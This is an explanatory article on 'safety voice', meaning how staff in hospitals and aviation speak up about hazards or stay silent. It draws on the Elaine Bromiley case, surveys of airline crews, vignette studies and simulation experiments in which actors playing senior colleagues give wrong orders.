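# Speaking up about safety concerns in hospitals, aviation and engineering

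## What speaking up about safety means

Speaking up about safety means telling someone that a situation is dangerous in time for them to act. Researchers call this safety voice. Most research on it comes from hospitals, with less on airline crews, bus and rail workers, oil and gas, and firefighting. Nearly all of it dates from 2010 or later. The person who first sees a hazard is often junior to the person who can remove it, and much of the research examines how that difference in rank affects the message.

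### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into an independent clinic in England for a routine operation on her nose and sinuses. *Accidents will happen* (Campbell, 2016) gives the times. She went under anesthetic at 8:35 in the morning, but the anesthetist could not insert a laryngeal mask, a device that sits over the top of the windpipe to keep the airway open. Four minutes later her blood oxygen saturation had dropped to 40 percent; a healthy reading is above 95. At about 8:43 he tried to pass a tube into her windpipe (intubation), and that failed too. A second anesthetist and an ear, nose and throat surgeon came to help. The three consultants kept trying until 9:00, when they got a different kind of mask in. She never regained consciousness and died on 11 April.

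Anesthetists call this emergency "can't intubate, can't ventilate". Under their written guidelines, getting oxygen to the patient comes first, so if the tube will not go in, they should stop trying and open the windpipe through the front of the neck. Michael Harmer, a professor of anesthesia, reviewed the case at the request of Elaine's husband. His *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (2005) found that the consultants had not followed the guidelines, and that people with their mix of skills could very easily have made the opening. He also wrote that nobody can say with certainty that it would have changed the outcome.

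According to *How mistakes can save lives* (Leslie, 2014), at least three nurses in the room saw the patient's blue face, erratic breathing, swings in blood pressure and convulsions, and were surprised that the doctors did not try to open the windpipe. One nurse brought in a tracheostomy set, the kit for doing this, and told the consultants it was there. Another phoned intensive care and arranged a bed. When she told the consultants, they looked at her as if she were overreacting, and she cancelled the bed. The nurses said afterwards that they had known what was supposed to happen but had not known how to bring it up.

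These details come from different sources. Harmer reported that the theater staff had the equipment ready and seemed surprised that nobody used it. The cancelled bed and the announcement about the tracheostomy set come from a later timeline that Elaine's husband, Martin Bromiley, compiled from Harmer's report and the inquest evidence. According to the timeline, the consultants ignored the offer of the set, but Campbell writes that they considered it an overreaction.

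The three experienced consultants did not take any of this up, perhaps because they barely registered that a nurse had warned them. Harmer thought they had become "oblivious to the passing of time", and the anesthetist told him he had no idea how long they had been trying. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, recognized the pattern of fixation on a procedure that normally works, a distorted sense of time, and hierarchy. Flight crews learn about it in human-factors training called crew resource management. *Lessons from the Bromiley Case*, a LITFL teaching page for emergency doctors, adds that the consultants were not talking to each other either. Nobody said aloud which emergency this was, and nobody was clearly in charge. On this evidence, it seems unlikely that any of the consultants weighed a nurse's warning and rejected it.

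### From hazard to prevention

*Speaking up can be difficult not speaking up could be fatal* (National Guardian's Office, 2021) lists four things a member of a medical team has to be able to do in a crisis: identify the problem, speak up, be heard and be listened to. The process of preventing a hazard can be divided further into six steps, and it can break down at any of them. Someone has to notice the hazard, judge it serious, decide to speak and find the words, and then someone else has to hear the message and act.

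Noticing a problem is easiest when an instrument gives a clear signal. During an anesthetic, a monitor shows a trace for each breath if the breathing tube is in the lungs, and a flat line if it is in the stomach. Judging how serious the problem is can be harder, because it often means weighing one's own view against that of someone better trained. The Bromiley nurses noticed the problem and judged it serious enough to book an intensive care bed.

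The main term for the stage at which people decide whether to speak is *safety silence*, which means having a safety concern and withholding it. Someone who has noticed nothing, or has noticed a hazard and thinks it harmless, is quiet but not silent in this sense. An observer in the room cannot tell that person from someone withholding a concern, which makes safety silence hard to measure.

Two features of a group affect the decision to speak up. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. *Power distance* is how far people in a group or country accept that some hold more authority than others. This is an attitude, so it is separate from the number of ranks. Two hospitals with the same grades of staff can differ a good deal in how natural it seems to correct a surgeon. Martin Bromiley, who has worked with experts from several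 dangerous industries and the military, told Leslie that the hospital was by far the most hierarchical workplace he had come across.

Deference can also lead people to use *mitigated speech*, which means phrasing a warning indirectly, as a hint or a question, out of respect for the listener's rank. Someone who announces that the tracheostomy set is available mentions only the equipment, so the listener has to infer that the speaker thinks it is time to use it. A colleague with attention to spare will usually infer this, but the consultants were too preoccupied.

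*Safety listening* covers the last two steps and is how people respond when they are told of a hazard, whether they act, inquire, dismiss it or ignore it. On the fullest account of the Bromiley case, the consultants dismissed what one nurse told them about the bed and ignored what the other told them about the set. Nobody is recorded as asking either nurse what she had seen. Harmer wanted an operating theater in which any member of staff feels comfortable suggesting a treatment, which would help with the decision to speak. He also wanted one designated person in every emergency to keep the record and call out how much time had passed. Speaking up in that role takes less courage, because interrupting is part of the job.

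### Safety voice and employee voice

Organizational researchers studied speaking up at work for decades before safety became a separate topic. They usually trace the idea to Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described how people unhappy with a declining organization may leave, stay loyal or voice their concerns. Later researchers use *employee voice* to mean employees' voluntary suggestions for improving something about work, such as a clumsy procedure.

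In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) systematically reviewed 48 articles reporting 50 studies. One of their questions was whether safety voice is a distinct concept or only a branch of a broader one. They combined the definitions they collected into one: explicit, voluntary communication to someone of equal or senior status, aimed at improving a situation the speaker perceives as unsafe.

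As behavior, they concluded, the two kinds of voice look much the same. A nurse who complains that there are no protective gloves is reporting a hazard, and she is also reporting that management has not done its job. The differences lie elsewhere:

- Safety voice concerns harm, so it is mostly a warning against something. Employee voice includes proposals for new and better ways of working.
- The speaker need not be an employee. Patients, relatives, passengers and bystanders all raise safety concerns.
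- Features of the hazard, such as how bad the harm would be and how fast it is coming, affect whether people speak.
- The price of silence can be an injury or a death within minutes, where unvoiced suggestions about work tend to cost job satisfaction or performance.

In some settings the law also requires or protects raising a safety concern, which makes it similar to whistleblowing. Noort and colleagues did not test the distinction with data, and they say the two concepts may be nearly identical in practice in organizations whose main business is avoiding harm. Their verdict of "related but distinct" seems fair conceptually, but it leaves open how much of the older research applies to safety concerns.

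The definition of speaking up is not fully settled. Kane, Munn, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, found 58 articles that focused on speaking up, of which only 43 defined it. Their own definition requires the professional to raise the concern with someone who has the power to address it, which is narrower than a definition that includes telling any colleague of equal rank. Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood (2025), in *Safety voice concept clean-up*, reviewed 86 studies and criticised the existing definitions, including the 2019 one, for leaving both "safety" and "communication" vague.

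How researchers define speaking up affects what they count. Noort and colleagues require the communication to be explicit, but researchers could disagree about whether the nurse who announced the tracheostomy set met that standard. One who thinks she did will record a warning that the consultants ignored, while one who thinks she didn't will record that she kept her concern to herself.

The review mainly catalogs 256 antecedents, which are factors that a study had linked to more or less speaking up. Of these, 94 concern the individual (expertise, seniority, fear), 78 the group, 64 the institution, 17 the hazard and three wider influences such as national culture. High workload appears 15 times, almost always as a factor that discourages speaking up. Fear of consequences appears 13 times and receptive listeners 12. These counts show how often a factor appeared, not how strong its effect was.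 The reviewers had planned to pool effect sizes, but dropped the plan because the 62 they found were spread across 42 different variables. The review also lists seven findings about how people word their concerns and 23 about what happens afterwards, about half of which concern physical harm. When the search closed in 2017, researchers knew a fair amount about what makes people speak up but very little about how listeners respond.

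Noort and colleagues also estimated how often people speak up, and found a weighted average of 44 percent across the 24 studies that allowed a figure. This is only a rough guide to the share of concerns that staff raise, though people often read it as a count. Many of the studies used rating scales, and the reviewers converted the scores to percentages, so that 4.5 on a five-point scale became 87.5 percent. Most of the data are also people's later reports about themselves, which the reviewers suspect run high because few people like to say they saw a danger and kept quiet. Of the 50 studies in the review, 41 come from health care and half from the United States.

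### When speaking seems worth it

Behind much of this literature lies a simple picture of the decision. Noort and colleagues, taking the phrase from earlier work by Milliken and colleagues, call it an "expected utility calculus": people compare what speaking might achieve with what it might cost them. Reduced to one line, the rule is

speak if *p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the listener heeds the warning, *H* is the harm that heeding it would avert, already marked down for the chance that the worry is mistaken, and *C* is the personal cost of speaking. All of these are the speaker's own estimates, on the speaker's own scale.

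Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nurse rates the harm her warning could prevent at 100 units. She rates the burden of speaking up at 5, which covers the effort of interrupting, a moment's embarrassment and perhaps a raised eyebrow, but no punishment. If her team takes up half of such warnings, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 100 = 50, far above 5, so she speaks. On another team, she has learned from experience that the surgeons take up only one warning in 25. The expected benefit there is 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is less than 5, so she keeps quiet. Poor listening alone is enough to silence her, since nobody on the second team has ever disciplined or shouted at anyone.

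Suppose the second team's managers attribute the silence to fear and run a campaign that makes speaking up more comfortable. What the nurse stands to lose by speaking falls from 5 to 2. Since 4 is more than 2, she now speaks, and a staff survey would show a marked improvement. But the surgeons still take up only one warning in 25, so patients are hardly any safer. For her warnings to protect patients, the managers would have had to change *p*.

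The Bromiley case exposes a weakness in the rule. If *H* is a human life, almost any chance of being heeded should outweigh an awkward moment, so by the rule the nurses should have shouted. One possible reason they did not is that the harm falls on the patient while the consequences of speaking up fall on the speaker, and people do not weigh the two equally. Another is that a nurse may assume the consultants already know what she knows, so telling them would add nothing; the review includes the belief that others know or are responsible among its antecedents. It is also doubtful that anyone calculates during an emergency. The rule is more useful for showing whether each factor encourages or discourages speaking up than for predicting what a given person will do.

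Noort and colleagues also infer from this that when a warning has little downside for the speaker and an accident would be terrible, sensible people will raise many false alarms for each correct warning. This is reasonable for the speaker, but because most warnings then come to nothing, listeners have some reason to discount the next one. A listener who does so lowers *p* for everybody.

### Silent or unheard

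Evidence about speaking up comes from several sources. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed staff about concerns they kept to themselves, and have staged experiments in which a superior makes a dangerous mistake. Cockpit voice recorders have preserved what crews said before crashes, and official inquiries have reconstructed the arguments among engineers before spaceflight accidents. Other evidence comes from trials of training courses and the files of confidential reporting systems. Each source misses something, which biases the findings. Surveys can reveal concerns that nobody voiced, but they depend on memory and candor. Cockpit recordings avoid that problem but can't capture concerns that a first officer left unspoken.

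Noort and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as a case of self-censorship, in which a supplier's staff suppressed a concern they had held earlier. Paul and colleagues instead put Challenger first in a list of disasters to which ignoring safety voice contributed. The kinds of evidence also disagree more broadly about whether people stay silent or speak up without being heard. The answer matters in practice because training juniors to be braver does little if seniors aren't listening, while teaching seniors to listen won't help much if nobody is talking.

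## Surveys and interviews: how often people say they stay silent

Most evidence of silence comes from asking people whether they have kept quiet. They often say they have, and a common reason they give is how they expected others to respond.

### Airline crews

For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline. On average, crew members said they stayed silent in about half of the episodes when they could have spoken up about safety. According to HuffPost, the airline had a good safety record and gave its crews better safety training than most, so they probably didn't stay silent because the airline was badly run.

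The sample included 261 captains, 334 first officers (the second pilot), 307 pursers (who lead the cabin crew) and 849 flight attendants. Each rated how often they spoke up about safety-critical information, from 0 for never to 100 for always, so the "half" is an average rating, not a count of incidents. *Speaking Up?* (2017), an online collection of aviation readings, reproduces the results by rank. The percentages below show the share of each group that chose each reason for staying silent on one occasion they remembered. People could choose several reasons.

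| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for speaking up (0–100) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
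| Negative impact on others | 24% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Poor relationship with supervisor | 0% | 20% | 26% | 35% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Lack of experience in the job or aircraft | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

Flight attendants rated themselves twice as high for speaking up as the pursers who supervise them, so silence does not simply increase as rank falls. This may be because flight attendants mostly speak to a purser in the same cabin, while pursers have to take concerns to a captain on a different team. The captains' 87 is hard to compare with the other ratings because Bienefeld and Grote defined speaking up as communication toward someone of higher status, and a captain has no superior on board.

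A British Midland flight crashed near Kegworth, England, in January 1989, killing 47 people. The left engine had failed, and the captain shut down the right one by mistake. Cabin crew could see fire on the left but never told the pilots. According to Grote (2018), in *Errors and Learning for Safety*, the surviving purser later explained that they had not wanted to undermine the pilots' authority.

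In the airline survey described in *When Silence Is Not Golden* (Barshi and Bienefeld, 2018), each crew member recalled one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a safety issue and later regretted it, then picked from a list of ten reasons. First officers and captains mostly wanted to protect a working relationship. One first officer saw a breach of procedure but did not want to be the troublemaker on the first day of a week of flying together. A captain worried about seeming like a boss who knows everything. Pursers were more concerned about delays, and one decided that a worry that might be wrong did not justify missed connections and paperwork.

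A guarantee against punishment would therefore address the reason that four in five flight attendants gave, but it would not help the captains, none of whom chose fear of punishment. It would also do little about futility, which half the flight attendants and a third of the first officers chose. One flight attendant had given up raising concerns because colleagues either did not want to hear them or laughed at the people who raised them, so what counts as silence in a survey was in this case caused by poor listening.

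The researchers adapted the list of reasons from a study of employees in general, and it has no entry for being unsure whether there is a hazard. The table does not support Barshi and Bienefeld's statement that uncertainty and self-doubt were among the most common reasons in the airline survey. The closest entry, lack of experience, drew at most 14 percent.

### What changes a clinician's willingness to speak

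When people recall times they stayed silent, the episodes differ in too many ways to show which feature kept them quiet. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, avoided this problem by writing short scenes, called vignettes, in which a colleague makes an error or breaks a safety rule. They gave these to 1,013 Swiss cancer doctors and nurses. The four basic scenes were a badly checked prescription, a missed hand disinfection, a safety rule skipped while preparing medication, and a safety rule skipped during a lumbar puncture (passing a needle into the lower spine). Each scene had eight versions, made by switching three details, such as whether the person at fault was a nurse or a doctor. Every participant received one randomly chosen version of each scene and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to speak up.

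Overall, 81 percent of the answers were above the midpoint of the scale. The share varied from 96 percent for one version of the prescription error to 45 percent for one version of the missed hand disinfection. Several details made a measurable difference, given here in points on the seven-point scale:

- Having several other staff present lowered willingness to challenge a senior doctor over a prescription by 0.37.
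- A senior doctor performing the lumbar puncture, instead of a junior one, lowered it by 0.33.
- When colleagues had already discussed the same medication violation and it had happened again, willingness fell by 0.28.
- An attentive patient lowered willingness to mention hand disinfection by 0.28, and a doctor at fault instead of a nurse lowered it by 0.21.
- A more dangerous drug in the prescription raised it by 0.19.

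Staff were about as willing to challenge a careless colleague as one who had made an honest slip, and a nurse's seniority had no clear effect in the medication scene. The repeated violation is the most relevant to the question of silence or poor listening, because it suggests that people give up after a warning has failed once.

Participants also rated how much harm the error could do, how uncomfortable they would feel about speaking, and how hard it would be to decide what to do. Willingness to speak was 0.18 points higher for each extra point of perceived harm, 0.15 lower for each extra point of discomfort, and 0.30 lower for each extra point of difficulty. So if a nurse rates a situation two points higher on all three, her predicted willingness to speak is about half a point lower, even though she thinks the patient is in more danger. This fits the suspicion from the Bromiley case that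 people weigh harm to a patient differently from trouble for themselves.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the details that the researchers switched between versions. The researchers assigned those details at random, so a difference between versions very likely reflects the detail itself. But each person gave all their ratings in one sitting, and someone who has already decided to stay quiet may justify that decision by calling the choice difficult.

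Staff with and without management duties gave nearly identical harm ratings. Those without such duties were more uncomfortable about speaking up and less likely to say they would. Once Schwappach and Gehring accounted for discomfort and difficulty, management duties no longer predicted willingness. Junior staff apparently recognize the danger as well as their seniors but find it harder to act on.

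The same researchers interviewed 32 doctors and nurses for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (2014). Twenty said they held back mainly because they did not want to expose or humiliate a colleague in front of others. More than a third worried that correcting a colleague at the bedside would damage the patient's trust. Thirteen avoided raising concerns with particular people they considered difficult. Residents (doctors in specialist training) expected their direct supervisors to challenge the most senior doctors. When those supervisors said nothing, the residents found it nearly impossible to step in.

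Everyone who spoke of preventing harm meant harm to a patient they could identify, and nobody mentioned protecting future patients by getting a practice changed. When an error happened too fast to stop, observers rarely raised it afterward, though doing so might have prevented the next one. This silence is easy to miss because no patient is in danger at the time.

### Unspoken rules

Many of the oncology staff could not say exactly what they feared. They had a vague sense that challenging a superior was inappropriate, and one resident said of correcting the head of department that "it is just not done". Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied such taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. They began with interviews in a large corporation, then used surveys to see how widely people held the beliefs.

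They identified five. The wording in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the paper, is terse, but the rules amount to this:

- The boss probably feels attached to the way things are done, so criticism of the work will sound like criticism of the boss.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
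- Speaking up harms a career.

People can hold these beliefs even under a manager who has never punished anyone. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper's explanation that, even without sharp fear, speaking up can feel risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". The beliefs appear to come partly from early experience of authority, and people carry them into new jobs. In the decision rule from the previous section, the speaker starts with a high estimate of the personal cost, *C*, even though the current boss did nothing to cause it.

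The second rule seems the most dangerous for safety, because a person who notices a hazard often has only a partial observation and no solution, and the accident may happen before the data are solid. The rule is reasonable for a proposal to reorganize the office, where waiting a month for better data does little harm. The original interviews were about suggestions for helping the company, though, so it is an inference that the rules work the same way in an emergency. The oncology interviews give this inference some support, since staff there doubted their own reading of an error when the person making it had more experience, and they avoided correcting people in public.

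### Inviting leaders and misleading error counts

If staff bring these assumptions with them, a boss who simply doesn't punish people may not change much. Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson (2006) studied a more active kind of leadership in intensive care units for newborns. They called it leader inclusiveness, meaning that leaders invite contributions and show that they value them. Staff in higher-status professions generally felt safer speaking up than those in lower-status ones, but the gap was smaller in units with inclusive leaders.

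Bienefeld and Grote (2014), in *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, found a similar pattern among 1,490 airline crew members. Those who saw their leader as inclusive felt more psychologically safe, and those who felt safer spoke up more within their own team. Whether pursers spoke up to the cockpit crew was related to how safe they felt within their own cabin team, but not to how inclusive they found the cockpit's leader or how safe they felt with the cockpit crew. This suggests that support from close colleagues can help someone challenge people they don't know. However, these are associations in survey answers, and people who speak up easily may also judge their leaders more kindly.

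Edmondson discovered the importance of leadership by accident in the early 1990s, while studying medication errors in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she writes that she expected well-led nursing units to make fewer errors, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

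Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to observe and interview the staff, without telling him what she had found. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake said a manager had made her feel like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

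Simplified, the relation is

recorded errors = actual errors × share that comes to light

Suppose a ward where staff discuss mistakes openly makes 20 medication errors in a month and records 18, while a punitive ward makes 40 and records 4. A hospital that ranks its wards by recorded errors will favor the punitive ward, even though it makes twice as many. If a new manager persuades the punitive ward's staff to report half their errors, its count rises from 4 to 20, although patients are as safe as before. A count of recorded errors cannot measure safety on its own, and rewarding wards for a low count gives staff a reason to hide mistakes.

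Eight units are too few to show how much of the difference came from reporting. Nurses in one of the units that reported the most errors mentioned the toxicity of the drugs they handled, so the units may also have differed in how closely staff watched for mistakes or how complicated their patients' treatment was. Error counts can be misleading even if leadership explains only part of the tenfold gap. Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety in a 1999 study of work teams, which gave the definition most later researchers use.

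### Feeling safe and expecting action

The NHS Staff Survey, an annual survey of health service employees in England, asks whether staff feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them in their organization. It asks separately whether they are confident that the organization would address the concern, a distinction that many studies do not make.

In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, published on 12 March 2026, 60.29 percent of staff felt safe to speak up, down from 61.83 percent the year before, Health Business reported in *NHS Staff Survey results published*. Only 47.59 percent were confident that their organization would address their concerns, down from 49.51 percent. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, found large differences between types of NHS trust, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. About 46 percent of staff in ambulance trusts did not say they felt safe to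 speak up, compared with 30 percent in community trusts.

The two figures differ by 12.7 percentage points, so at least 12.7 percent of respondents, about one in eight, felt safe to speak but did not expect the organization to address the problem. The real share could be much larger, because some people may have expected action but not felt safe to speak.

The gap also appears when concerns are serious. *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), by the National Guardian's Office, reports that in the 2024 survey 71.5 percent felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8 percent expected their organization to act on them. The office, which was set up to lead the NHS's network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, calls this an "action gap". In the decision rule, feeling safe corresponds roughly to a low personal cost, *C*, and expecting action to a high chance of being heeded,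 *p*.

Staff may have low confidence even when managers take their concerns seriously. A manager may agree that a ward is understaffed but have nobody to send. NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* reports that more than two-thirds of staff felt unable to do their job properly because of staffing levels, so many concerns may be beyond what a single hospital can fix. Managers may also act without telling the person who raised the issue. The survey measures what people expect, and finding out how often they are right would require following actual concerns to their outcome.

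### Where self-report fails

People's accounts of their own silence are least reliable when they cover a long period. The airline crews had to sum up years of flying as a number between 0 and 100, and they probably thought mostly of the episodes they remembered best. The reasons they gave cover fewer cases, because they were asked only about silences they regretted. This left out anyone who kept quiet, saw nothing go wrong and forgot about it. Memory is less of a problem when researchers interview people right after a staged error, as they have done with residents who had just faced a wrong order in a simulator.

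Social desirability, people's wish to look good, probably inflates reports of speaking up, as Noort and colleagues suspected. Willingness to speak up was 81 percent in the oncology study's imagined scenes, well above the airline crews' average of 52 percent for what they had actually done. The two groups differ too much for a clean comparison, but it is certainly easier to challenge a senior doctor on paper than in person. The oncology staff also had time to think, which people in a real emergency often do not.

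The wording of a survey question can affect the reported rate of silence about as much as respondents' honesty does. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) and Crucial Learning, a company that sells communication training, sponsored a survey of more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports that 32 percent said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 percent in 2005. In the same survey, 53 percent of those who had seen mistakes in care said they confront the person directly and express their full concern. A reader who saw only the first figure would think silence much more common than a reader who saw only the second.

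Hindsight can lead people to over-report silence. After an accident, a survivor may remember a faint unease as having known that something was wrong, and so report staying silent when they were closer to confused at the time. People may also prefer to blame their silence on a frightening boss when they were simply unsure of themselves.

Some people never stay silent because they have no concerns to raise. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) used a questionnaire that asks staff separately how often they had safety concerns, voiced them and held them back. The answers can distinguish a ward where staff have few concerns from one where they withhold them, but can't reveal hazards that nobody noticed. Staff who no longer see a skipped safety check as dangerous will truthfully report few concerns and almost no silence.

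## Simulation and laboratory experiments: challenging a superior who is wrong

In an experiment, researchers create the hazard and watch how people respond, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. In most experiments on speaking up, an actor plays a senior colleague who makes a dangerous mistake. The share of participants who follow a dangerous order has ranged from one in nine to nearly all, depending on the setting.

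### A telephone order for twice the maximum dose

In the best-known experiment, reported by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty in a working hospital and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, he asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorization when he arrived in about ten minutes. None of the nurses had met him, hospital rules did not allow medication orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list.

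Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them before any of it reached a patient. At another hospital, the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. This second group was mostly students, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison can't show how much nurses overestimate their willingness to refuse, though it is still a good reason to distrust what people say they would do.

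In interviews soon after the call, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was over the limit. The rest said they had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. If these accounts are true, few of the nurses were withholding a concern, and the experiment is weaker evidence of safety silence than the 95 percent figure suggests. However, some may have given these answers to avoid embarrassment. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused, which suggests that at least a few had thought about refusing.

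Rank and Jacobson repeated the call with 18 nurses in 1977. This time the caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew, the drug was one they knew, Valium, and they were free to consult colleagues. Two prepared the overdose. According to Spiegeloog's *Power*, the other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct.

Because the three changes were made together, nobody can tell which one mattered. Knowing the drug probably helped the nurses see that the dose was wrong, since with Astroten, nurses had only the label to judge by. Having colleagues nearby let them check a doubt without confronting the doctor. To separate their effects, researchers would need eight groups of nurses, one for each combination of the three changes.

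Working professionals still follow bad orders in newer studies. Simply Psychology summarizes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it.

### Blood for a patient who had refused it

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested whether a less hierarchical team would make it easier to resist a consultant. They recruited 49 anesthesia residents at two universities in Ontario and told them the exercise was about teamwork. They introduced the consultant, played by an actor, as a new staff member the residents could expect to work with on their next rotation.

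The simulated patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood transfusions. During the operation the patient bled severely, and the consultant told the resident to give blood. Actors also played a surgeon and two nurses. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a team following either a hierarchical or a non-hierarchical script, and balanced the two groups by year of training.

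They graded how strongly each resident objected on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale. Advocacy means stating a concern or proposal, and inquiry means asking about the other person's plan. A later version of the scale, written for a scenario in which a doctor keeps failing to insert a breathing tube, gives:

- 1 for saying nothing
- 2 for an oblique remark, such as reading out the oxygen saturation
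- 3 for asking about the plan or suggesting a backup
- 4 for doing so repeatedly and starting a discussion
- 5 for a crisp statement that this is a safety issue
- 6 for trying to take over, calling for help or stopping the doctor from trying again

Most residents in both groups checked the blood and gave it, and the median score did not differ between the groups. Year of training did make a difference. Final-year residents challenged the consultant effectively, while second-years typically asked one question or made one objection and then stopped.

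Hierarchy may still matter despite the null result, because the researchers varied how friendly the team was but not the difference in rank. In both groups the order came from a consultant whom the resident expected to meet again, and a few minutes of friendlier behavior from the team may do little to offset that.

Two doctors objected to the scenario. Dolenska (2013), in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, pointed out that under UK law a refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if it is in writing, signed before a witness, and states that it applies even when life is at risk. Without such a document in the notes, the consultant's order could have been legal. D. Nethercott, in a letter printed below Dolenska's, argued that the ethics were not clear-cut either. Nethercott recalled colleagues debating at length whether to give blood to a real patient who had refused it and was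 bleeding to death.

UK law does not apply in Ontario, but the second objection is serious. A resident who privately agreed with the consultant that saving the patient's life came first would get the same score as one who was appalled and said nothing.

### What the residents said afterwards

Members of the same team interviewed 44 of the residents, whose accounts suggest that many did see something wrong. One had planned to phrase an objection as a question so that the consultant would not feel challenged, a deliberate use of mitigated speech. Another had connected the bag of blood to the patient's line but did not think of this as giving blood, because someone else had made the decision. Residents often assigned responsibility to their superiors in this way. One described being a guest in the consultant's operating room, and another cared most that the regulator would not hold a trainee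 responsible if there were an investigation.

The anesthesiology residents had learned early to defer to consultants. One resident came in early on the first day of training and prepared drugs for the first patient. The consultant threw the drugs in the garbage and did not speak to the resident again until after lunch. At one of the universities, residents kept a secret book of how each consultant liked things done. Another resident's father, also an anesthesiologist, had advised his son to swallow his pride and go along with whatever the consultant said.

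The researchers compared the five residents who had challenged most strongly with the five who had challenged least. They had the impression that the strong challengers thought more about what would happen to the patient (*H* in the decision rule) and the weak challengers more about what would happen to themselves (*C*). Ten people are too few to establish this, but the same pattern appeared among the oncology staff, whose discomfort predicted silence even when they saw the danger.

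Consultants are usually right and other safeguards catch many of their errors, so a resident who keeps quiet rarely sees harm result. The researchers suspect that this makes silence seem safe. Residents appeared to fear that a strong challenge would make things worse, but the researchers found no account of one that had. This is weak evidence that strong challenges do no harm, because few residents had made one, and residents described their experiences of challenging decisions as more often bad than good.

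Not all of the residents wanted a less hierarchical team. Some said somebody has to be in charge in a crisis, and praised consultants who gave clear directions but changed course when a colleague offered a better idea. The interviews also followed a debriefing in which an investigator revealed the deception and taught the residents how they could have challenged the order. Residents who had just given blood against a patient's wishes also had a motive to blame the hierarchy. Even after the debriefing, some insisted that they would avoid conflict with a consultant next time too.

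### Changing the superior

Other experimenters varied the behavior of the person giving the order rather than the team. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, taught medical students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important and told others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told both groups to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

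Friedman, Hayter and Everett (*Power and conflict*, 2015) put anesthesia trainees in an airway emergency with a consultant who was either strict and exclusionary or open and inclusive. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions that gave the trainee four chances to object. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (*Gender, power and leadership*, 2017) used the "can't intubate, can't ventilate" emergency that killed Elaine Bromiley. They randomly assigned respiratory therapists, who help manage patients' breathing, to assist either a male or a female anesthetist.

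The results conflict. The *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| | Participants | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydor and colleagues | 49 anesthesia residents | Hierarchical or flatter team | Strength of challenge | No difference in medians |
| Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | 55 medical students | Surgeon encouraged or discouraged comment | Questioned the order and did not cut | 82% against 30% (*p* < 0.001) |
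| Friedman and colleagues | 34 anesthesia trainees | Inclusive or strict consultant | Strongest challenge | Median 3.5 against 3.0 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Pattni and colleagues | 29 respiratory therapists | Female or male anesthetist | Strongest challenge | Median 4 against 3 (*p* = 0.017) |

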